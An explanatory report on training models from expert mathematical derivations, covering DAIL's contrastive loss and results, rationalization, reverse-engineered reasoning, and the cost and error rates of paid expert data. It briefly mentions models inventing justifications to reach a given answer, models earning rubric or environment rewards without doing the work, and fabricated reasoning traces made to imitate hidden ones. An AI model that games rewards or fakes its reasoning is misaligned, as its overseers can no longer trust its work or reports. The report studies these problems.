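Suppose the expert's proof begins by reflecting a point across a line, but the student starts to set up coordinates. The informed copy assigns this a low probability and writes about a reflection instead, and the student continues with the new plan. The informed copy also takes over wherever several wordings are plausible, because none of them then reaches a probability of 0.8, so it may write much of the text. With thresholds of 0.99 or more, the text was again full of references to the solution.

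A complete trace can run to tens of thousands of tokens, so Mendes and colleagues stopped the reasoning models' rollouts after 256 tokens. These models therefore trained only on the start of an approach to a proof.

### Omitted steps and invented justifications

Experts leave out steps that their readers can supply. One geometry solution in the training data relies on angle AOM being acute without proving it, and the rewritten version adds the proof. Another typical omission is the whole calculation behind "solving with the quadratic formula, we obtain". The missing steps are sound, so a capable model can restore them.

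Rewriting can also add errors that the expert never made. The informed copy is given the final result, and when its own derivation leads to a different one, it may invent a reason to switch to the given result. In one of Mendes and colleagues' examples, the model derived a value with an irrational part and then ignored that part to get the known answer. A student that learns to do this will do badly on new problems, where it isn't given the answer.

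Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, give some idea of how often a model relies on a solution it can see. They tested Qwen3 models on problems that the models had failed 12 times. Adding a worked solution to the prompt raised accuracy from below 3% to between 41% and 64%, but only 45.7% of the newly correct responses were self-contained, and 33.3% closely copied the solution. On another set of problems, 87.5% were self-contained, so problem difficulty probably matters a lot.

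### A loss that discourages jumping to known results

Ordinary SFT would teach the student the invented justifications along with everything else. To avoid this, Mendes and colleagues added another frozen copy of the model, whose prompt contains the problem and a bare list of results. A program extracts the numbers from the expert's solution (and simple formulas, for proofs) and discards the reasoning that connects them. With only this list to go on, the model tends to jump from one result to the next. The loss is

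$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{|r|}\Big(D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\text{full}}\big)-\gamma\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\text{list}}\big)\Big)\right].$$

Here *r* is the rewritten solution, and the three *p*'s are the probabilities that the student, the informed copy and the list-only copy give to each possible token at position *t*. The KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. The first term therefore moves the student's probabilities closer to the informed copy's, and the second moves them away from the list-only copy's. Mendes and colleagues set γ to 0.1, so the first term has ten times the weight of the second.

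Suppose the next token can either begin a justification or state the next result. The informed copy gives the justification a probability of 80%, and the list-only copy gives it 20%. The first term alone is lowest when the student also gives it 80%, but the whole loss is lowest at about 84%. Where the two copies agree, the loss is lowest when the student matches them. The second term therefore changes what the student should learn only where seeing the expert's reasons, and not just the results, changes what the model writes.

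On BeyondAIME, a set of 100 hard competition problems, the untrained model solved 41 at least once in 128 attempts. Training with only the first term, which imitates the informed copy, raised this to 44, and adding the contrastive term raised it to 46. Most of the gain thus came from imitation, and a difference of two problems is weak evidence that the contrastive term helps. The comparison with ordinary SFT is more convincing, because SFT gave the best scores on the training problems but lowered performance on new ones, whether it used the expert's text or the model's rewrite.

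### Large gains with 128 attempts, almost none with one

Mendes and colleagues built two datasets. For the first, they started with 903 AIME problems and kept the 417 that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct failed in all 32 attempts. Volunteers on the Art of Problem Solving wiki wrote the solutions, and when a problem had several, the informed copy saw all of them. The second dataset contains 669 Olympiad problems with proofs all written by Evan Chen, who coaches the US team for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Standard RLVR couldn't use these problems because an automatic check of final answers can't grade such proofs.

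The table shows Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before and after DAIL training on the 417 AIME problems. GPQA-Diamond is a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry.

| Test | Problems | pass@1 before | pass@1 after | pass@128 before | pass@128 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 60 | 9.8% | 8.8% | 51.7% | 63.3% |
| BeyondAIME | 100 | 4.1% | 4.3% | 41.0% | 46.0% |
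| IMO-AnswerBench | 400 | 6.8% | 6.4% | 33.5% | 37.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 198 | 34.1% | 35.1% | 85.9% | 84.3% |

With one attempt per problem, the trained model was practically no better. No score changed by more than one point, and two of the four fell. With 128 attempts (pass@128), it solved 7 more problems from AIME, 5 more from BeyondAIME and 17 more from IMO-AnswerBench. Mendes and colleagues report pass@128 gains of up to 31%, but the largest in the table is 11.6 points, or 22% of the starting score, so the 31% presumably comes from their experiments with Qwen3.

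Pass@128 counts a problem as solved if any of 128 attempts is correct, which helps a user only if something can pick out the correct attempt. Varied guesses also raise the score. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 128 different random guesses would include the correct one about 13% of the time. BeyondAIME's answers aren't limited to that range, so its smaller gain is more trustworthy. GPQA questions have four options, so random guessing would almost always succeed within 128 attempts, and only pass@1 is informative.

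Reinforcement learning with GRPO on the same 417 problems changed pass@128 by less than two points on each mathematics test. GRPO on more than 40,000 problems raised pass@1 on AIME to 12.0%, higher than DAIL's score, but lowered pass@128 to 41.7%.

Mendes and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on the 669 proofs. They cut off the models' reasoning after 512 to 4,096 tokens and asked for an answer. At pass@128, the trained models, given half as many tokens, did about as well as the untrained ones. On GPQA, pass@1 again barely changed, rising from 46.2% to 46.9% at the shortest limit and falling from 55.1% to 54.7% at the longest. All of the tests had short final answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether training on an Olympiad coach's proofs helps a model write better proofs. It also doesn't show whether the advantage would remain if the models could reason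 for as long as they usually do.

DAIL also needs a reasonably strong starting model. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved 24% of BeyondAIME problems within 128 attempts both before and after training, and its pass@1 fell from 0.64% to 0.47%.

A model that can solve more problems, even if only occasionally, could be a better starting point for RLVR. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning*. They gave a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model partial human solutions to Olympiad problems it solved less than a quarter of the time, and had it reason from the beginning. They fine-tuned the model on the correct results and its own unaided successes, then applied RLVR. The final model was more accurate on AIME and BeyondAIME than one first fine-tuned only on its own successes. Training directly on the human solutions gave much weaker results before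 and after RLVR. This is the best evidence that rewritten human solutions can improve more than pass@128.

### What the expert's solution contributes

A model that can rewrite a full solution might also be able to work from the answer alone, which Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested in *STaR*. They start with about ten worked examples in the prompt. The model attempts every training problem, and the researchers keep the reasoning wherever the answer is right. For the problems it missed, they give the model the correct answer and it writes a justification, a step known as rationalization. They then fine-tune the original model on the kept reasoning and the justifications, without the hints, and repeat the process with the improved model.

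Rationalization raised the accuracy of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, from 68.8% to 72.5% on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life. On GSM8K it made almost no difference, raising accuracy from 10.1% to 10.7%. It had supplied only 0.5% of GSM8K's training problems, compared with 8.5% for CommonsenseQA, so the model apparently could seldom derive a mathematical answer even when it was given the answer. Many of the justifications for everyday questions were empty. Some consisted only of the claims that the answer must have a certain property and that the chosen option had it.

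Mendes and colleagues used rationalization as a baseline on their 417 problems, and it lowered Qwen2.5's performance. They conclude that hard problems require an expert's guidance as well as the model's own wording. They may be right, but the comparison doesn't establish this, because the baseline used ordinary SFT, which also lowered performance when the text followed an expert's solution. A cleaner test would apply DAIL's loss to text that the model wrote from the answer alone.

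Qiu and Agarwal ran a control of this kind on a related method, on-policy self-distillation, in which a student model writes its own attempt and learns to match the next-token probabilities of a copy that has seen the worked solution. They compared these informed copies with copies that had seen only the problem. After 100 updates, the students of the uninformed copies scored 15 points higher at 4 billion parameters and 9 points higher at 8 billion. The gains came mainly from having a copy in Qwen3's "thinking" mode supervise a student that was answering without it, not from the worked solutions.

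One reason may be that knowing the solution doesn't make a model good at spotting mistakes. The copies given the solution flagged only 13% to 25.5% of the passages that contained an error. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also tested self-distillation on code, science and tool use, and found that its gains often didn't carry over to unseen problems. DAIL trains on different text with a different loss, and Qwen2.5 has no thinking mode, so a thinking mode can't explain DAIL's results with that model. Still, nobody has shown how much of DAIL's gain would remain without the expert solutions.

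### Working backwards from a finished text or a decision

In fields such as fiction, no answer key exists, but good finished work is plentiful. Wang, Que and colleagues (2025) used it in *Reverse-Engineered Reasoning for Open-Ended Generation*. They start with a request *x* and a good text *y* and look for the plan *z* that makes the text least surprising to a model:

$$z^*=\arg\min_z\;\text{PPL}(y\mid x,z).$$

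A model drafts a plan, then rewrites it one segment at a time, keeping a new version only if it lowers the perplexity (PPL) of the text. The researchers produced 20,000 plans this way from Reddit stories, Project Gutenberg classics and responses in public datasets.

The researchers mixed the plans with existing reasoning traces and fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model. The model scored between 70.6 and 73.7 in the six areas of WritingBench, a test of professional and creative writing, compared with 73.4 to 78.1 for GPT-4o. Using the first drafts of the plans instead of the refined ones lowered its score in every area, by 2 to 6 points. Language models graded the writing, so the scores may partly reflect those models' biases. Low perplexity also doesn't show whether a plan is useful or gives away the text, although the prompts discouraged copying.

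An expert's decision contains even less than a finished text. In *LeAct*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) recover reasoning from programs that act well but never explain themselves, such as poker solvers. The student model sees a hand and a rough description of the solver's strategy, for example "mostly fold with occasional calls", and writes eight explanations. Each one gets the score

$$\Delta(z)=\log p_\theta(\text{action}\mid\text{state},z)-\log p_\theta(\text{action}\mid\text{state}).$$

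An explanation that raises the probability of the solver's action from 20% to 60% scores about 1.1. The researchers keep the two best explanations with positive scores, fine-tune the student on them and repeat the process.

In Flop Hold'em, a simplified poker game with about a billion distinct situations, the student won 0.06 ± 0.013 big blinds per hand against a model that had learned the solver's actions without any reasoning. It won by a similar margin against a model that had trained on its own most solver-like attempts. In a smaller game, picking explanations by score worked better than picking them at random. A high score means that an explanation leads the student to the right move, not that the explanation is true. The method also began with explanations from a stronger language model, so it involved distillation.

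*TraceForge* (Wang, 2026) applies the same idea to commercial models whose answers are visible but whose reasoning is hidden. One Qwen model learned to write reasoning traces that end in a given answer, and another learned to tell those traces from real Qwen ones. A 9-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on 5,000 of Claude Fable 5's coding answers with these invented traces scored 68.3% on HumanEval+ and 59.5% on MBPP+, two tests of writing short programs. With Fable 5's own traces, the scores were 64.6% and 52.4%.

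This striking result is only weak evidence that models learn best from familiar text. Each result comes from one run, and the HumanEval+ score of the model trained on Fable 5's traces fell from 66.5% to 33.5% during training, then recovered to 64.6%. The report also advertises a service that supplies the traces. No human wrote any of the training solutions, so the results provide no direct evidence about expert derivations.

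### When an expert is still needed

DAIL's experiments didn't strictly need human solutions. A 7-billion-parameter model had failed to solve the 417 AIME problems, but much stronger models could already solve most problems of that kind. Mendes and colleagues compared DAIL with distillation from a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, using the same number of training tokens per example. DAIL scored higher under the shortest reasoning limit (18% versus 15% at pass@128) and lower under the longest (49% versus 55%). A developer with access to a stronger model's traces therefore has little reason to pay for human solutions.

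The case for experts is stronger for the developers of the best models, who have no better model to learn from. They would need problems that people can solve and their own models can't, and very few of those are left in mathematics. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) describes 372 results that OpenAI released on 6 October, including proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture and of L = BPL, two long-standing goals of complexity theory. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) reports that Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models in November to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, with 17.4 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. Anthropic and OpenAI separately proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP, a few days later, he writes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

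Models that can do this are unlikely to learn a missing technique from an Olympiad solution, but they may have more to learn about explaining what they find. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, told Aaronson that the AI's paper was "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help". Mathematicians could write readable versions of such proofs, which might teach models to write more clearly. DAIL assumes that experts supply the solutions, whereas here they would explain solutions that models had already found. No experiment has tested whether this works.

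A known answer may be enough to train a model on a problem it never solves. *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) turns such problems into multiple-choice or fill-in-the-blank questions, which the model has some chance of getting right. In its experiments, training on these easier versions also improved performance on the original problems. An expert may also be able to write less than a full solution. *Is More Privileged Information Better?* (2026) proposes showing the informed copy of the model a structured guide to the problem instead of a complete solution, which ties the useful ideas to one particular wording and set of calculations.

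Neither shortcut helps much in medicine or law, where many questions have no single answer that a program can check. An expert's response may be the only reliable guide there. Mendes and colleagues tried DAIL on 1,529 examples from HealthBench, a set of health questions, and showed the informed copy both the expert's response and the grading criteria. The overall score on harder questions was 0.16 both before and after training. The communication score rose from 0.59 to 0.63, and the score for following instructions fell from 0.63 to 0.57.

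That result comes from one small model and one dataset, but there are reasons to expect difficulty in medicine. A program can extract the intermediate numbers from a mathematical solution for use in the contrastive loss, but a diagnosis rarely has such a clear list of results. Invented justifications are also harder to catch when a bad argument for the right treatment looks much like a good one. And a higher chance that at least one of 128 responses is good does little to help a patient or doctor who can't tell which one it is.

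## What an expert derivation costs to write and check

The cost of a written derivation is mostly pay for the expert who writes it and the experts who review it. Public evidence is patchy. One participant has described what OpenAI paid for a large batch of expert answers, and reporters have interviewed contractors about their pay. Most of the other evidence comes from job advertisements and from prizes for questions that a model answers incorrectly. This evidence suggests a price of a few hundred dollars for a problem that takes an expert about two hours. Audits of expert-written questions give some reason to doubt that paying experts reliably produces correct work.

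### Hourly pay by field

The Information's *Will DeepSeek Hurt Scale AI's Business Model?*, apparently from early 2025, gives the most useful account of an actual payment. It reports that OpenAI paid at least 300 people $100 an hour to answer PhD-level questions in subjects including medicine, law, linguistics and physics. One question asked biologists to compare laboratory methods for measuring how variants of regulatory DNA affect gene expression, and to recommend one for testing thousands of variants on less than $50,000. An answer took about two hours on average, so the writing alone cost about $200. These figures come from one person involved in the project, but they are better evidence than an advertisement because they describe money paid for answers that OpenAI used to improve its models.

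Nearly all figures for late 2026 are advertised rates. The best-sourced are Bloomberg's, reported in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Mercor, which recruits experts for AI developers, posts rates on its own site, and its *Radiologist* advertisement lists writing reference solutions among the duties. *The AI Training Rate Card*, from the job board AITraining.jobs, gives medians calculated from many platforms' listings.

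| Field | Advertised hourly rate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Civil rights law | up to $400 | PYMNTS, October 2026 |
| Condensed matter physics | $170 | PYMNTS, October 2026 |
| Software engineering | up to $120 | PYMNTS, October 2026 |
| Emergency medicine | $100 to $200 | Mercor, around January 2026 |
| Radiology | $125 to $140 | Mercor, undated |
| Management consulting | $100 | Mercor, around January 2026 |
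| Mathematics and science, open to US residents | $90 (median) | AITraining.jobs, December 2026 |

The job board's figures need the most caution because it benefits if the work looks well paid. AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Coding Jobs* (2026) discloses that the board may earn a commission when someone signs up through its links. Its data are still useful for comparing platforms. For mathematics and science roles open to US residents, the median runs from $37 an hour at one platform to $114 at another. For law roles in all countries it runs from $20 to $141, and for medicine and nursing from $37 to $180. The $400 rate for civil rights attorneys is therefore far above what most legal work of this kind pays. AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026) gives a median of $50 for all kinds of work, including transcription and simple labelling.

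An advertised rate also doesn't show how many hours of work are available, as EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* (2026) points out. It gives an average of $110 an hour for Mercor, but it is a brief secondary report and doesn't explain how the average was calculated. Mercor paid out more than $1.5 million a day in late 2025, according to Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*, which summarises another Bloomberg report. About 30,000 people work on its platform each week, according to Josh Dzieza's *你可能會是下個目標* (2026), a repost of an article for The Verge and New York Magazine. If Mercor pays $1.5 million every day of the week, these figures give a rough average of $350 per person per week, or about three hours at $110. Most contractors must get only a few hours of work a week or earn much less than $110 an hour, and probably both.

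Pay can also fall after hiring. Dzieza interviewed more than 30 workers, and nearly all of those at Mercor said that demands increased as projects went on, while pay and time allowances shrank. One writer's third project was almost the same as the first but harder, with no extra time and $8 less an hour. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes highly precarious work that pays $150 an hour or more. The $100 an hour that OpenAI paid is a reasonable figure for an estimate, but it could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, and by more in law or medicine.

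### Payments for very hard problems

Some buyers pay by the problem. When the research institute Epoch AI recruited authors for FrontierMath, a benchmark of original mathematics problems, its *Question Writer, Math Benchmark (Contractor)* offered $300 for the easiest acceptable questions and up to $1,000 for the hardest, plus $2,000 a month for full-time authors. Epoch AI expected a full-time author to earn about $10,000 a month and write 30 to 100 questions over the four-to-six-month project. An author who earned that for five months would have cost $1,000 a question if they wrote 50 questions, or $500 a question if they wrote 100.

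These amounts cover more than a derivation. The contributors also had to invent test problems, keep them off the internet and review one another's work. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 of the problems to evaluate models, owns them and has access to most of the solutions. A developer who already has problems and needs only solutions should be able to pay less.

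Humanity's Last Exam, a 2025 benchmark of 2,500 specialist questions from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500, a total of $500,000. Contributors had to submit a written explanation of each answer, which is close to a derivation. The prizes come to an average of $200 per question across the final 2,500, but most questions earned their authors no money, only a chance of co-authorship.

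Mendes and colleagues, who developed the DAIL method of rewriting expert solutions, give a higher figure, writing that expert data could cost "upwards of $1,000 per sample". Their only source is Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI*, which reports that mathematicians writing FrontierMath's hardest tier would receive $7,500 for each problem that o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, couldn't solve. The article gives no price for a derivation.

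That reward was for writing a problem that a particular model, o4-mini, couldn't solve, which took many failed attempts. One number theorist watched the model solve a PhD-level problem in about ten minutes. Thirty mathematicians spent a weekend on the task and ended up with ten problems that it couldn't solve. If all ten earned the reward, the total was $75,000, or $2,500 per attendee. A derivation for a research-level problem could well cost more than $1,000, and Epoch AI's payments make that plausible. But the $7,500 reward isn't evidence for it, and the figure shouldn't be used as a typical price for derivations of ordinary competition or examination problems.

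### Estimating the cost of a dataset

A simple formula combines pay, time and rejected work. Let *w* be the hourly rate for writers and reviewers, *h* the hours needed to write a derivation, *n* the number of reviewers, *r* the hours each reviewer spends, and *a* the share of derivations that the reviewers accept. The cost of each accepted derivation is

$$C=\frac{w\,(h+n\,r)}{a}.$$

If writers and reviewers earn $100 an hour, a derivation costs $200 to write if it takes two hours and $100 to check if two reviewers spend half an hour each. If the reviewers accept 80% of derivations, each accepted one costs an average of $375 ($300 / 0.8). The hourly rate and writing time match the account of OpenAI's project, but the reviewing time and acceptance rate are only illustrative.

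At that price, the 50 derivations that volunteers wrote for NVIDIA's study would have cost $18,750. A set of 1,000, the size of LIMA's or s1's, would cost $375,000. The next table changes one input at a time.

| Change | Cost of each accepted derivation | Cost of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | $375 | $375,000 |
| $50 an hour | $187.50 | $187,500 |
| $400 an hour | $1,500 | $1,500,000 |
| 8 hours to write | $1,125 | $1,125,000 |
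| 2 hours for each reviewer | $750 | $750,000 |
| 40% accepted | $750 | $750,000 |
| 100% accepted | $300 | $300,000 |

A small change in the acceptance share affects the cost slightly more than the same percentage change in any other input. If the share falls by a tenth, from 80% to 72%, the cost rises by 11%. A 10% increase in the hourly rate raises the cost by 10%, a 10% increase in writing time raises it by 6.7%, and a 10% increase in reviewing time raises it by 3.3%.

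Across real projects, though, the hourly rate and the writing time affect the cost most. Accepting every derivation instead of 80% would save only $75 per derivation, whereas hourly rates differ more than tenfold between jobs, and a hard problem can take days. The two also multiply. If a derivation takes eight hours to write and everyone involved earns $400 an hour, it costs $4,500. A developer can reduce the cost more by choosing the subject and difficulty of the problems than by managing the writers well.

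The formula leaves out the recruiting company's fee, project managers' salaries and the cost of finding suitable problems. It also assumes that the developer pays in full for rejected work and throws it away. If writers can repair most rejected derivations in a few minutes, the true cost is closer to $300 than to $375.

### What each kind of check misses

How certain the reviewers can be after their half hour depends heavily on how they check the derivation. The cheapest check is to compare the final answer with one already known to be correct, which a program can do for almost nothing. This misses faulty reasoning that reaches the right answer, like the two mistakes that cancel out in the divisibility problem. It also doesn't work for proofs, or for a new problem whose answer only the writer knows. For some open problems, a program can test a proposed solution even though nobody knows one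 in advance, but experts have to build that program. Epoch AI sells access to such programs and says that paying mathematicians is its main cost.

A second expert can instead solve the problem without seeing the first solution. If each expert independently makes a mistake on 10% of problems, both will be wrong on only 1%, and their wrong answers will often differ. But their mistakes aren't always independent, since an ambiguous question can mislead two careful people in the same way. Matching answers also don't show that the written steps are sound. And solving a problem again can cost as much as solving it the first time. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) reports that its problems typically take experts hours or days, so a half-hour review would rarely be long enough to solve one again.

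Reviewers can also judge the derivation line by line. The best-known example is PRM800K, the dataset of step labels that OpenAI released in 2023 with *Let's Verify Step by Step*, by Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues. Annotators marked each step as positive, negative or neutral until they reached the first mistake. They produced about 800,000 labels on 75,000 model-written solutions to 12,000 problems. A reward model trained on the labels chose from 1,860 attempts at each of 500 MATH problems and was right 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for a reward model trained on final answers.

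Line-by-line review catches mistakes that cancel out, which answer matching misses. Reviewers are worse at noticing omissions, such as a case the writer never considered. They also get tired. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* describes model-written proofs with a crucial mistake deep in a tedious calculation, where readers easily overlook it.

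Suppose 20% of submitted derivations contain an error. If two reviewers each independently catch 80% of the bad ones, about 1% of the accepted derivations will contain an error. If each catches only 30%, about 11% will. Careless reviewing also makes the derivations look cheaper because more of them pass. The formula gives $371 per accepted derivation with the careful reviewers and $334 with the careless ones. A high acceptance share is therefore evidence of quality only if someone has measured how many errors the reviewers miss.

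Formal proof checkers such as Lean give the strongest guarantee. The expert or a model translates the derivation into a formal language, and the software accepts it only if every step follows from the rules. The software doesn't check whether the formal statement means the same as the original question, so a mistranslation can lead to a valid proof of a different statement. It also doesn't check the original prose, so a model trained on that prose could still learn from a gap that the translator filled only in the formal version. Medicine and law usually have no equivalent checker.

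### Errors in work by paid experts

FrontierMath shows how many mistakes can survive expert writing and review. Epoch AI's advertisement described review by other authors as essential to a low error rate. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that a review using AI flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems in May 2026, and that Epoch AI then had people examine them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that an update in June addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, according to the secondary site systems-analysis.ru.

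The changes affected the wording of problems and the way the benchmark grades answers, and some of the errors may have been small, so the 42% is not the share of worked solutions that were wrong. But if 42% of a set of $375 derivations were unusable, each usable one would have cost about $647. The audit also suggests that developers should have a strong model look for errors first, then pay a second expert to check only the places it flags.

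In 2025, FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI for science, audited the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam and estimated that published research directly contradicted the answers to about 29% of the text-only ones. It noted that the benchmark's reviewers didn't have to verify an explanation fully if doing so would take more than five minutes. The benchmark's organisers later found that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers in biology, chemistry and health.

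The organisers' selection method probably made this worse. They kept questions that leading models had answered incorrectly, and a question with a wrong official answer easily meets that criterion. If contributors submitted 1,000 questions, 50 of which had wrong answers, and the models solved 90% of the sound ones, the organisers would keep 95 sound questions and all 50 bad ones. The error rate would rise from 5% of the submissions to 34% of the final set.

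A developer who buys derivations only for problems that its own model fails will see the same effect. The case for using experts is strongest on these problems, but a model's disagreement with the expert is also most likely to mean that the expert is wrong. These derivations therefore need more checking than those for ordinary problems, which raises the cost of the most valuable ones.

Easier problems have fewer errors, though GSM8K has more than its original checks suggested, which found 1.7% disagreement. For GSM8K-Platinum, a cleaned version released in 2025, researchers at MIT had several leading models answer the 1,319 test questions, then read the 219 on which at least one model disagreed with the official answer. They removed 110 questions, mostly because the wording was ambiguous or inconsistent, and corrected the answers to another 10 (less than 1% of the test set). In total, about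 9% of the questions were faulty.

### When contributors use a chatbot

A developer who pays for human-written derivations may receive text written by a model. Data companies forbid contractors from submitting such text, and the companies' employees told Dzieza that screening it out is a "constant battle". Mercor has contractors install software that monitors their computer activity, but the ban is still easy to get around. One retail expert had to invent requests that a model would fail to carry out. When the time allowed for each task dropped from eight hours to five and then to three and a half, the expert switched off the monitoring and asked two chatbots for ideas. The expert then had another chatbot check whether the result sounded like AI and, if it did, make it sound more human.

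The case shows how cutting time allowances can backfire. In the cost formula, halving the writing time to one hour seems to reduce the price from $375 to $250. If the rush lowers the acceptance share to 50%, the price rises to $400. If the writers keep up by using chatbots and the reviewers don't notice, the price stays at $250, but the developer is paying for text it could have generated itself.

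Models often learn more from model-written solutions than from human ones, so a derivation that an expert secretly took from a chatbot isn't necessarily bad training data. It does the most harm on problems that models can't solve, where it is likely to be wrong but will read smoothly enough to get past a hurried reviewer. Secret chatbot use also undermines research on whether human-written solutions are better for training, because nobody can be sure which solutions people wrote.

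Barber and Denain heard similar worries when, for Epoch AI, they gathered accounts from 18 people at AI developers and their suppliers. One researcher asked how to make sure that contractors are "not just using LLMs". The founder of one supplier said that finding experts isn't especially hard, but managing them and controlling the quality of their work is. That fits the evidence from FrontierMath, whose problems contained many errors even though highly qualified people wrote them.

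### Worked answers, rubrics and test environments

AI developers still buy worked answers. One job Dzieza describes is writing a "golden output", the ideal response to a request. Some contractors must also explain every step they took to reach it, in the voice of a chatbot thinking to itself. Dzieza doesn't say whether they record their thinking as they work or reconstruct it afterwards, which makes it easy to leave out dead ends.

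Much of the work now goes into grading instead. A rubric is a checklist of what a good response must contain. For the question about DNA variants, it might give one point for naming a method that can test thousands of variants at once and another for staying within the $50,000 budget. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) explains that developers use rubrics to train and evaluate models. A second model can apply the checklist to each attempt and turn the result into a reward, which makes something like RLVR possible in fields with no single correct answer. Dzieza reports that AI companies collectively spend billions of dollars on professionals who write such criteria.

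Rubrics are economically attractive because they can be reused. A rubric can score thousands of different attempts, including good ones the expert never thought of, while a derivation gives the model only one text to imitate, however many times the model trains on it. Writing a rubric doesn't necessarily take less work, though. In one Mercor project, contractors spent several hours per task writing a request, the ideal response and a detailed checklist for it. That work gave the buyer both a demonstration and a way to grade other attempts.

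Other experts help build environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model can act and a program or another model grades the result. Barber and Denain describe environments that copy spreadsheet programs or an Airbnb-style booking site, and others that give the model code with a bug to fix. They found that most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, though rare ones cost $20,000. The software costs extra, from about $20,000 for a copy of a website to around $300,000 for a good replica of a complex product such as Slack. Suppliers charge four or five times as much for material they agree not to sell to anyone else.

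A $375 derivation is therefore near the lower end of what developers pay for a single task. Training on a task can cost more than buying it. Barber and Denain cite Mechanize's estimate of about $2,400 in computation per task, so saving a few hundred dollars by buying a lower-quality task could waste much more in computation. Mechanize benefits from this argument because it sells high-quality tasks, but the argument holds if its estimate is even roughly right.

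With rubrics and environments, models learn to earn the reward without doing the work, for example by looking up the solution, and suppliers said preventing this takes many rounds of revision. Several people also told Barber and Denain that they want the model to succeed at least 2% or 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. If the model fails every time, they need another expert to solve the task blind to find out whether it is possible.

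Laboratories don't publish how much they spend on each kind of work, so it's unclear how far they have shifted away from worked answers. In Barber and Denain's interviews, reinforcement learning was the main use for environments, but one person reported growing demand for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), especially for models that alternate between reasoning and using tools. Another said that developers behind the leaders tend to prefer SFT because large-scale reinforcement learning is hard to set up. SFT needs only one good example of a task, whereas reinforcement learning needs a reliable grader and attempts of varying quality. Written derivations make the most sense where an expert can produce a good answer but nobody has found a reliable way to grade the model's answers.

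## Demonstrations and preference data compared on the same budget

In the two hours an expert takes to write one derivation, they could judge several pairs of model-written responses, so a developer with a fixed budget has to decide how much of each to buy. OpenAI and Meta bought far more judgments than demonstrations for their early assistants. Researchers have since tested different splits. With more than about 1,000 examples, a small share of demonstrations followed by a larger share of preference data or reinforcement learning mostly worked best. But the best split depends on what each example costs, and expert derivations cost far more than the demonstrations in these experiments.

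### What OpenAI and Meta bought

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, for which about 40 contractors wrote demonstrations and ranked model outputs. The demonstrations covered about 13,000 prompts and the rankings about 33,000, with four to nine responses ranked per prompt. Ranking *K* responses gives *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so each prompt produced between 6 and 36, and the whole set produced between 200,000 and 1.2 million. These comparisons overlap heavily. When the researchers shuffled them into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, so they processed all the pairs from a prompt together.

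*Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta collected 27,540 demonstrations and 1,418,091 comparisons for its chat models, or about 51 comparisons for every demonstration.

Both companies found that the quality of demonstrations mattered more than their number. Meta's results improved notably when it set aside millions of examples from other sources and used fewer, better ones from its own vendors. OpenAI fine-tuned a separate GPT-3 model on each of two public collections of language tasks, using about a million examples from each. Both models did slightly worse than one trained on the contractors' demonstrations. Ouyang and colleagues thought this was partly because the public collections favour tasks that are easy to score, such as classification, whereas more than half of customers' requests were for open-ended writing or brainstorming.

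Meta's researchers also compared 180 human-written examples with responses from the fine-tuned model and found that the model's were often just as good. They took this as a reason to move annotators from writing responses to comparing them. This reasoning wouldn't apply to problems on which experts still write much better answers than the model. For the next generation of models, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of training, each with new preference labels and new demonstrations.

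These figures show what two companies chose, not that 51 to 1 or any other ratio was best. LIMA, trained on 1,000 demonstrations and no preference data, had already performed competitively with some preference-tuned assistants.

### Why judging can be easier than writing

Recognising a good answer often takes less time and skill than producing one. Finding the two prime factors of 8,051 by hand might take several minutes, but checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes seconds. *Llama 2* makes the same argument about prose, noting that people who aren't artists can still appreciate and criticise art. It adds that annotators probably differ less when they compare answers than when they write them. A model trained on their written answers learns from the poor ones too.

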